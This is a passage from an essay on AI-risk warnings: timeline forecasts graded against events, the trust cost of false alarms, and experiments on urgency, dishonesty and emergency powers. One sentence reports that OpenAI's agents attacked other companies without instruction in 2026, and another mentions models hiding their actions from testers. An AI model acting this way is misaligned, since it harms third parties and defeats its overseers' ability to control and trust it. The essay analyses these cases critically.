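PauseAI adds that organised, peaceful movements make violence less likely, because the alternative is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". This is plausible, but PauseAI has an interest in believing it. Moreno-Gama spent two years on its server and evidently did not find a peaceful outlet there that satisfied him. However, he had never taken part in anything PauseAI organised, so his case is a poor test of whether taking part would have helped.

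People have a right to warn others of a danger, but they are still responsible for how they phrase the warning. David Krueger's comparison with a gun to everyone's head, for example, could lead listeners to think of force as self-defence. A speaker can describe the same danger, give an honest estimate of its probability and date, and explain which lawful actions might reduce it. Anyone who tells a large audience that extinction is near and that politics has failed has given most of the emergency argument for violence, and should expect a few listeners to conclude that violence is justified.

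## Forecasts of AI emergencies and the cost of false alarms

Someone who warns that an AI catastrophe is near may also lose their audience if the predicted date passes and nothing happens. Some of these warnings are now old enough to check against events. Several of the best-known ones are hard to score because they lack a date or a probability.

### Four warnings

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a passable news story from a short prompt. OpenAI withheld the full version because people might use it to invent news, impersonate others or automate spam. Journalists described the model as "too dangerous to release", but OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence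 of misuse. By then two young computer scientists had published their own copy.

GPT-2 did not cause the feared harm. AI-written spam and impersonation became common a few years later, with much better models. The nine-month delay was a precaution with few downsides, but it gave critics an example they still use when a company calls its own product dangerous.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no company paused. The six months referred only to the length of the pause, though some people count the letter as a false alarm because no catastrophe occurred in that time. The institute asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" but gave no date or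 probability for that loss. It also warned that developers could not reliably control their systems, a warning that looks more credible since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked other companies without being instructed to.

Dario Amodei gave a more precise warning to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would fill in the steps most people are missing to carry out a large biological attack. The three years ended in July 2026 without any publicly known attack of that kind. That doesn't show he was wrong, because he was warning about what AI would enable people to do, whether or not anyone did it.

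Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested part of that ability in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks in a real laboratory that resembled the steps for making a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the others, which is no real difference, but the trial was too small to exclude a useful benefit. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models dated from the early end of Amodei's window, so his warning looks premature for 2025 and remains largely untested for the much stronger models of 2026.

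*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave the most dates. In its scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Neither date has arrived. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to around 2030 by November 2025, which some critics took as a retreat, but he and his colleagues moved their dates much earlier during 2026.

According to Todd, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The milestone was set for March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would take 26 to 33 months and arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. Revenue, however, has grown faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company has annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion that month.

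### Slow forecasts of capability

Todd's October 2026 review covered 18 months of forecasts, including his own:

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
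| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most forecasters' but still far too low. He thinks he gave too much weight to the possibility that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow down again. He also thinks he misread test scores, overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

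Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd says that a listener who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Most forecasters underestimated what the models could do, but were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which now concentrates on AGI, so he has some stake in the conclusion. But he reports his own failures, and readers can check the numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict him, since by mid-August it had marked four of its five settled predictions as missed. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the ledger collects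 the most publicized predictions and marks them as hits or misses, so it mostly covers confident executives who named early dates. Todd also counted forecasters who got much less attention.

Fast progress supports only part of the argument from emergency. Someone who predicted in 2023 that AI would soon solve famous problems in mathematics was right about its abilities, but a catastrophe also depends on what the systems do with those abilities and whether people can stop them. Sceptics can point out that AI is now far more capable than most forecasters expected and has not caused a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence against the more pessimistic views, because most of the gravest warnings concern systems that can outwit everyone, and those don't exist yet.

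If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the public record of such warnings will contain only failures, however good the forecasters are. It is fairer to judge forecasters by their smaller predictions, such as whether models will learn to hide what they are doing from the people testing them.

### Why good warnings often fail

If someone accurately warns of dangers that each have a 10% chance of happening, about nine in ten will not happen. After ten independent warnings, there is still a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none has come true. After 20 the chance is 12%, and it takes 44 to bring it below 1%. But a forecaster who gives each of a hundred separate dangers a 10% chance and sees none of them happen has almost certainly been exaggerating.

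People should often act on warnings that will probably turn out to be false. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) uses the standard rule that a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the size of the loss. For example, a $25 precaution that prevents a $100 loss is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 25%.

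LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, used the same rule in an experiment with university students. Each student managed a town's roads through 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer aid that followed this rule perfectly recommended salt on 45 nights. The temperature stayed above freezing on 29 of them, so 64% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, even though the aid gave the best possible advice.

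### A warning and the trust it uses up

Even when people would be right to act on a warning, it may not be worth giving, because a false alarm can make them ignore the next one. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which a warning would save 100 lives, the warning saves 10 lives in expectation. If there is also a 20% chance of a bigger disaster later, in which a warning that everyone trusted would save 1,000 lives, the audience's trust is worth 200 lives in expectation.

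If a false alarm drives away 5% of the audience, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 200, or nine lives, so the warning is barely worth giving. If it drives away 10%, the loss is 18 lives, and the forecaster seems to do better by keeping quiet.

But silence can also destroy trust. If the first disaster happened and half the audience left because the forecaster had known of the risk and said nothing, the expected loss would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 200, or ten lives. With this loss included, warning people is better unless a false alarm would drive away more than about 11% of the audience.

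A forecaster can also state the probability. People who hear "a 10% chance" may be more forgiving when nothing happens, but fewer of them may act:

| Warning | Share who act | Audience lost after a false alarm | Lives saved now | Lives lost later | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is coming" | 100% | 5% | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| "A 10% chance" | 60% | 2% | 6 | 3.6 | +2.4 |
| "A 10% chance" | 30% | 2% | 3 | 3.6 | −0.6 |

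Short timelines also weaken the reason to protect trust, since someone who is sure the decisive event will come in 2027 may see no harm in exaggerating now.

Forecasters who warn about the same danger also share an audience. One who exaggerates gets all the extra attention, but the audience comes to trust all of them less. Each therefore has a reason to exaggerate more than is good for the group.

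### What happens after false tornado warnings

The 5% in that example is invented, and researchers disagree about how much false alarms reduce trust in practice. Much of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%. If forecasters issued fewer warnings, they would also miss more tornadoes, and Simmons and Sutter found that this would roughly cancel out the benefit of fewer false alarms.

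In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of warnings were false, and the weather forecaster James Spann had "no doubt" that the false alarms killed people in the 2011 tornadoes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a similar problem in the town of Carnation, where an evacuation alarm has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drives to the evacuation site and finds that "nobody's coming up".

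Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached a different conclusion after surveying 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate predicted neither whether people there took shelter nor how common they thought false alarms were. People who believed false alarms were frequent were more likely to protect themselves, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more warnings of every kind.

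But nearly all of these people lived where false alarms were very common. The average false alarm rate in their counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of them lived where every recent warning had been false, so there was little variation to reveal an effect. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2015 survey by Trainor and others, in which people were just as bad at judging the local rate but were less likely to act where it was high. Simmons and Sutter had the advantage of counting casualties instead of relying on what people remember doing, but areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons their analysis missed.

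LeClerc and Joslyn isolated the effect by controlling the false alarms. They set the computer aid to recommend salt at a 10, 20, 30 or 40% chance of frost, which produced false-alarm rates from 68% down to 53%. Students made the worst decisions when the rate was highest, but they also did worse when it was lowest than when it was slightly higher, because the aid then failed to recommend salt on some nights that needed it. A slightly lower rate made no significant difference. A forecaster who tries to protect their reputation by waiting for near-certainty may therefore gain little credibility and leave people exposed.

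### Stating the odds

Students in the same experiment made better decisions and followed the advice more often when they also saw the probability of frost. In an earlier version without probabilities, students followed the advice for only three nights on average before giving up. Explaining the mathematics behind it did not help. Students apparently wanted the probability so they could decide how much risk to accept.

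Bolton and Katok found much the same when students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. A recommendation without a probability was better at keeping students to what they would normally have done, but a probability was better at persuading them to do something different, as an alarm is meant to do. Recommendations alone also lost more credibility after false alarms, because they had sounded certain. Giving both brought most of the benefits of each.

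In *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, Ugarov (2023) asked Americans how they would respond to tornado warnings that gave a probability. Most expected to do something once the chance of a tornado nearby reached 20%, whereas an ordinary warning implies a chance of about 35%. Ugarov estimates that warnings with probabilities would save lives but increase the total time people spend sheltering or watching the weather. He still puts the net benefit at $76 million to $139 million a year, because people whose time is most valuable to them could wait until the risk was higher.

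Legislators and journalists have less patience with AI forecasts than people have with forecasts of a storm near their home. A range of dates with a probability attached to each makes a poor headline, and listeners tend to remember one year. *AI 2027* is an example, because its authors' median forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published it. The title helped the scenario spread, but it also made it easy for critics to call the forecast wrong in January 2028.

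### Y2K and warnings that people heed

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banking, power and other systems could fail, and governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the "Y2K bug" had been a hoax.

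The Y2K fault was real, and engineers could show it by setting a computer's clock forward and watching an unrepaired program fail. They missed some cases, including a system in Sheffield, England, that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and led a hospital to give more than 150 of them wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome. But countries such as Italy and Russia did far less to prepare and also had few serious problems. They probably depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that others had paid for, and the richer countries probably also spent too much.

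The accurate warning was that these systems would fail unless someone repaired them. A conditional warning like this can be true even if the disaster doesn't happen, which protects forecasters whose audience listened. It also gives bad forecasters an excuse, since anyone can claim that their warning prevented a disaster. Engineers could test that claim by running the unrepaired program, but nobody can observe what would have happened if AI companies had ignored a warning. AI forecasters can partly make up for this by saying in advance what successful prevention would look like, such as a company canceling a training run it had announced.

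### After the prophecy fails

Psychology has a famous story about people who predicted a disaster that didn't come. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had told her a great flood would come on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe her.

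*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that when the saucers didn't come, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. It also reports that members who had previously avoided publicity now tried eagerly to win converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts, and try to reduce it. Persuading other people to share a belief makes it feel less foolish.

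Kelly (2025) challenges this account in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, using Festinger's papers, some of which an archive had only recently opened. The papers show that the group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. Martin's main followers wrote to magazines and planned a book, and the researchers noted a "vigorous attempt to sell" the prophecy to visiting teenagers.

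The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry, and wrote that he could probably have taken over the movement. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts had gone, Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the light. One of the paid observers faked messages from aliens for another member.

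The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, and Kelly found no defence of the failed prophecy in any of them. He also cites research on other religious groups, including two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, in which a failed prediction reduced recruiting rather than increasing it.

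Kelly's evidence about recruitment and interference is strong because it comes from the researchers' own notes. His claim that Martin gave up her belief is less persuasive, because someone who says she never expected a real spaceship may be protecting her self-respect, much as Festinger's theory would predict. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says that Kelly pays too little attention to how Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. Gulyas also thinks that flaws in this one study weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly suggests. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, points out that if Kelly is right, the psychologists ironically persuaded the world that their own bold but failed prediction had come true.

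Martin gave up the predicted date but kept the worldview. For people who expect an AI emergency, doing the same is a more plausible danger than a sudden burst of fervour. They can postpone the date two years at a time without ever asking whether they were right to live as though it were certain.

### Agreeing to reconsider in 2028

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted on LessWrong in 2025, proposes that people worried about AI "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically the same. Its author expects them to say instead that timelines were a little too short but AGI is still just around the corner, and compares this to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever.

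The post is mainly about what constant alarm does to people. Its author, part of the community since 2011, says two decades of frightening people into action have caused burnout, deceit about what some projects were for, and "a ton" of reasoning that the ends justify the means. The author thinks terrified people easily lose track of ordinary morality, and admits to having done so. This is one person's impression, but that person shares many of the community's fears.

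The first reply argued that 2028 is a poor test because most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so few of them expected anything terrible by 2028. A quiet start to that year would be weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe. Suppose someone is undecided between two views, one giving a 30% chance of catastrophe before 2028 and the other 3%. If no catastrophe happens, their confidence in the more alarming view should fall only from 50% to 42%.

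Forecasts of capability are easier to test. If one view gave an 80% chance that AI would automate programming by 2028 and the other gave 20%, someone who thought the two views equally likely should lower their confidence in the first from 50% to 20% if AI missed that date. The post's condition, that things feel the same as in 2025, already looks unlikely to be met after the progress of 2026. But the post could still be right about the effects of fear, and people can reconsider those without waiting for a date.

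A promise to reconsider matters most for someone who has already set aside a rule because of a forecast. They could agree that the exception ends on the forecast date unless people who did not make the forecast renew it. For example, a researcher who stops sharing safety results because they expect AGI in 2027 could give the results to a colleague with instructions to publish them in January 2028. If the researcher then moves the forecast to 2029, the colleague can decide whether to wait.

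## Experiments on hurry, crisis and moral judgement

People who distrust emergency reasoning often assume that urgency makes people drop moral rules they would otherwise keep. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea since 1970, usually by giving some people a few seconds or minutes to act and others longer. The results are much more mixed than the best-known experiment suggests. The time limits are also usually far shorter than the months or years an AI forecast leaves people to think.

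### Late for a talk on the Good Samaritan

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) describes an experiment with 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either on jobs for seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured man after two religious officials have passed him by. An assistant then sent the student to another building to record the talk. He told some students that they were late, some that people were ready for them, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. The researchers had arranged for a man to sit slumped in a doorway along the route, coughing and groaning as each student passed.

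Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those who were late. On several occasions, a student hurrying to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. Students who had prepared that talk helped more often than the others (53% compared with 29%), but the sample was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

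The famous 10% also represents only one student, since the percentages fit groups of 8, 22 and 10. If two more of the late students had stopped, the figure would have been 30%. Hurry probably reduced helping, but the experiment can't show by how much.

When researchers interviewed the students afterwards, almost all of those who had hurried recalled the man as someone who might have needed help. Many had not realized this as they passed him. Others seemed anxious, and had apparently decided to keep going because the assistant was relying on them. Both groups still accepted that one should help people in distress. An engineer rushing to release an AI model might similarly fail to recognize a warning sign, but we can learn little from the experiment about someone who decides, after long thought, that the emergency justifies fraud.

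### Eight seconds to judge a killing

Other researchers have asked people to judge imaginary killings in a hurry. Many start from the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that people have a quick emotional reaction against harming someone and need time and effort to override it by counting the lives saved. If Greene is right, hurried people should keep to moral constraints more often.

In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) found some support for this. They gave 67 psychology students in Basel ten dilemmas to read. Some students then had at most eight seconds to say whether the harmful act was right, while others had to wait three minutes before answering. In three of the dilemmas, people could save a group only by deliberately killing an innocent person, for instance by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Hurried students rejected the killing 52% of the time,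 compared with 31% for the others. In a second experiment, 80 students were told either to answer quickly or to think carefully, and the figures were almost the same, at 50% and 32%.

Haste made no clear difference in the other seven dilemmas, where the harm was a side effect or less personal. Suter and Hertwig also gave 34 students a distracting task during the three minutes. These students rejected the killing 31% of the time, as often as those who had been free to think about it. So the delay seems to have mattered, but perhaps not because it allowed careful conscious reasoning.

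A much larger study did not confirm the pattern. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, presented four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the rest could not answer until 35 seconds had passed. The table gives the share who thought it right to sacrifice one person to save several:

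| Dilemma | Answered within 35 seconds | Answered after 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a runaway trolley onto a track with one worker | 66% | 59% |
| Push a stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley | 25% | 15% |
| Divert deadly fumes into a room with one patient | 59% | 55% |
| Throw an injured person out of a lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant. People in a hurry were more willing to push the stranger, which contradicts Greene's theory, but if anything they were less willing to empty the lifeboat. It is hard to think of a general rule about haste that explains both results.

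One weakness of the study is that its 35-second limit may not have hurried people much. Tinghög and colleagues checked that time pressure made people answer more intuitively, but they used a different puzzle with a limit of only seven seconds. They also cite a series of experiments by Cummins and Cummins, with 508 participants in total, in which a time limit did make people less willing to sacrifice one person for several. Greene's theory also has problems. When he and his colleagues made 82 people do a second task while judging dilemmas, the extra task slowed decisions to sacrifice someone by about three-quarters of a second but did not make them less frequent. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique of the theory, discusses that experiment at length.

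Haste may also make people apply their rules carelessly. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, a 2024 experiment, players chose whether to cooperate with a partner or betray them, and could then punish each other. With less time, they punished betrayal less and cooperation more. This resembles the behaviour of the seminary students who failed to recognise that someone needed help.

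### Why months of urgency may differ from seconds

Someone who expects superintelligence in two years has plenty of time to think and can use it to build a case for an exception. The British ministers who approved the bombing of German cities, and Ellison at Alameda, were likewise under pressure but not acting on their first impulse.

If Suter and Hertwig are right, long deliberation could be more dangerous than hurry. The students in their study accepted more killings when they had time to think. Someone who spends a year thinking about human extinction may likewise reason themselves out of a rule they would have kept in a sudden crisis. But three minutes in a laboratory is very different from a year of worry, and a year also gives friends and critics time to object. Experiments with short deadlines therefore can't settle whether prolonged urgency weakens moral rules.

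### Lying about dice

Answers to imaginary dilemmas may also differ from what people do when breaking a rule would benefit them. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, asked 76 students to roll a die three times under a cup so that nobody else could see it. The students had to report only their first roll, and a higher number earned them more money. Honest reports would average about 3.5. Students who had to answer within 20 seconds averaged 4.56, while those with unlimited time averaged 3.87.

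A person who always reports the best of three rolls will average about 4.96, so the results are what we would expect if nearly three-quarters of the hurried students and about a quarter of the others had done this.

In a second experiment, 74 students rolled only once, so they had no other roll to report. Those with eight seconds reported an average of 4.38. Those with unlimited time reported an average of 3.42, which is consistent with everyone telling the truth. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cheat for money, and that time helps them resist unless they have an excuse. In the first experiment, the excuse was having seen a higher number, even though the students knew it didn't count.

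Later evidence has weakened the claim that haste causes cheating. Early critics using a different design could not cleanly reproduce the effect. Shalvi and colleagues replied in 2013 with *Honesty requires time*, citing supportive findings from three laboratories. But FORRT's *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one direct replication attempt, by Van der Cruyssen and colleagues in 2020, and classes it as failed.

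Van der Cruyssen and colleagues repeated the second experiment twice and published their plans in advance. They tested 428 people in large groups and then, to match the original more closely, 297 people in small ones. Time pressure did not increase cheating in either attempt. In the first, the results were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one, and in the second, about 10 times as likely. They did not repeat the experiment with three rolls, so their results are little evidence of whether excuses encourage people to cheat when they have time.

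Other experiments found that time pressure made people more honest. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Nils Köbis and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement. They found that encouraging people to act on intuition increased cheating when the loss fell on something abstract, such as the researchers' budget, but had no significant effect when cheating hurt a particular person. On this account, a hurried executive might be more willing to cheat thousands of unseen customers than to cheat a colleague.

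Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, tested the explanation on 764 people in China and did not confirm it. In an online dice game, they told half of the players that a higher payment would leave less for another participant. About 27% of hurried players cheated, compared with 25% of those without a time limit, which is no real difference. Players cheated more when they thought another person would lose money (30% against 22%), perhaps because they saw the game as a competition.

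Cheng and colleagues also doubt the evidence behind the meta-analysis. Journals seem more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and many of the studies tried to make people rely on intuition by tiring them or showing them suggestive words, methods that have often failed to replicate. But the time limit in Cheng and colleagues' own experiment was weak. Hurried players took 10.4 seconds on average and the others took 14.1, so the experiment compared hurried people with people who were only slightly less hurried.

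### How people get to the answer they want

More time also lets people look for reasons to believe what they would like to believe. The psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed research on motivated reasoning in 1990 and found that people's freedom to do this is "constrained by their ability to construct seemingly reasonable justifications", as quoted by Shalvi and colleagues. People try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, so they believe they are being objective, even though they search their memories and the evidence selectively.

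In a classic study published in 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez told students that a strip of paper dipped in saliva would test for an enzyme deficiency linked to later pancreatic disease. They told some students that the paper would change colour if they were healthy, and others that it would change if they had the deficiency. The paper was ordinary and never changed colour.

Everyone saw the same unchanged strip, but students who thought it meant they were ill waited longer before deciding the test was finished than students who took it as good news. They were also more likely to test themselves again, and they rated the test as less accurate. Some extra care is sensible when a diagnosis is serious, since a mistake could lead to needless treatment. But false reassurance can be just as dangerous, and the students who received good news accepted it quickly.

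Batson, who had helped to run the seminary experiment, later studied how people make a selfish choice look fair. As Shalvi and colleagues describe it, he and his colleagues asked each participant to decide whether they or somebody else would do an unpleasant task, and provided a coin they could toss to decide. Among those who said they had used the coin, about 85% assigned the task to the other person. A fair coin should have favoured only half of them, so about 70% of those who lost the toss must have ignored the result or found a way to avoid following it.

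Neither experiment involved an emergency, but people in a long emergency would have time to fall into the habits that participants showed in both. An executive who wants to keep building AI might accept one reassuring safety test but order three more after a worrying one. An activist might look for every flaw in a hopeful forecast but not in a frightening one. This is why it is worth asking whether the opposite evidence would have changed a speaker's conclusion.

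### What people gave up during the pandemic

The Covid pandemic let researchers study how fear affects people's principles in a real crisis that lasted for months. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. Early in the pandemic, an average of 77% of people said they were willing to give up some civil liberties, with shares ranging from 42% in Japan to 83% in China.

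People who worried more about health were more willing to give up their rights, but something else, such as age or trust in government, might explain both. Alsan and colleagues therefore used weekly changes in regional death rates to estimate the effect of worry itself. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in worry raised willingness to give up one's own rights by 10.5 percentage points and willingness to sacrifice a free press by 17.4 points.

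Alsan and colleagues also ran an experiment within a survey of more than 13,000 people in seven countries. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw photographs of overwhelmed hospitals and explanations of how fast the virus could spread and how social distancing could slow it. This made them more worried. The researchers estimated that the added worry raised willingness to give up one's own rights by 16 percentage points, support for relaxing democratic procedures by about 14, and willingness to download a contact-tracing app by 22.

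This is stronger evidence than the laboratory studies provide that a sense of crisis makes people more willing to suspend rules, but it does not show that they were wrong to do so. Alsan and colleagues suggest that each person gives up a liberty once the danger passes some threshold, which may be higher for privacy than for a free press. On this view, a person who learns that the danger is greater can change their mind without changing their principles, as a threshold deontologist would.

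One result suggests that the thresholds moved too. Alsan and colleagues asked how many lives the government would have to save before people would support tracking the sick, or tracking everyone. Among those who had not seen the material, the average answers were 49 and 55 lives. The added worry lowered them by about 11 and 14. Someone with a fixed view of how many lives justify a loss of privacy should give the same number whether the pandemic is mild or terrible. The photographs may have made the deaths easier to imagine, and Alsan and colleagues did not try to separate a changed estimate of danger from a changed threshold. But anyone who sets a threshold for breaking a rule should probably write it down before they are frightened.

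In every country, people with less income or education were less willing to give up their rights. In the United States, Black people were less willing than white people, although Covid hit Black communities especially hard. Alsan and colleagues connect this reluctance with the long struggle for equal rights, and with how few other ways disadvantaged people have to influence a government. People who have had to fight for protections may know better what losing them would mean, so an emergency plan made only by the well-off and well-connected is likely to underestimate that loss.

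People's willingness to give up rights also changed as the pandemic continued. The working-paper version, by Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), found that the link between this willingness and perceived risk stayed fairly constant. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people want their rights back when they feel safer. But people could expect an AI catastrophe for many years without a comparable moment when the danger visibly falls.

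Researchers could use the same method to study emergency reasoning about AI. They might show some people forecasts of superhuman AI in 2027 and others an expert forecast for 2050, then ask both groups whether they would support secrecy, fraud or sabotage to prevent a disaster. A second version could keep the date fixed and vary the chance of extinction, which would separate the effect of nearness from that of high stakes. The pandemic surveys can't do this, because Covid was already killing people and most of the measures were legal.

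### What governments do with emergency powers

Governments, unlike most individuals, often have a legal way to suspend normal rules. According to the book *State of Emergency* (2024), half of the governments whose constitutions provide for a state of emergency declared one during the pandemic. The other half faced the same virus without declaring one, so a grave danger doesn't always require a formal exception.

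Declaring an emergency also doesn't guarantee a better response. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) compared deaths from natural disasters across countries, adjusting for how many people each disaster affected. They found that more people died where a state of emergency gave the government greater advantages. This surprised them, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Another possibility is that badly run countries tend to have both sweeping emergency powers and poor rescue services.

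Disasters also harmed basic rights more in countries where the government could easily declare an emergency. Autocracies were more likely than parliamentary democracies to restrict freedoms such as speech and movement. These findings fit the worry that people with a low bar for exceptions will make too many of them, although a comparison between countries can't prove that the low bar caused the harm.

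Strict rules do not always restrain governments either. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 (about 13%) as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones. Unlawful declarations were also more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This is not necessarily an argument against the requirement, because each additional rule gives a government another way to act unlawfully. The unlawful declarations might also have done even more harm if nobody had been able to call them unlawful.

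A state of emergency may also threaten democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. If a democracy normally had a 4% chance of starting to decline in a given year, that would raise it to 7%, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. The comparison can't show how much of the increase the emergency powers caused. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and war or terrorism can lead to both the declaration and the decline.
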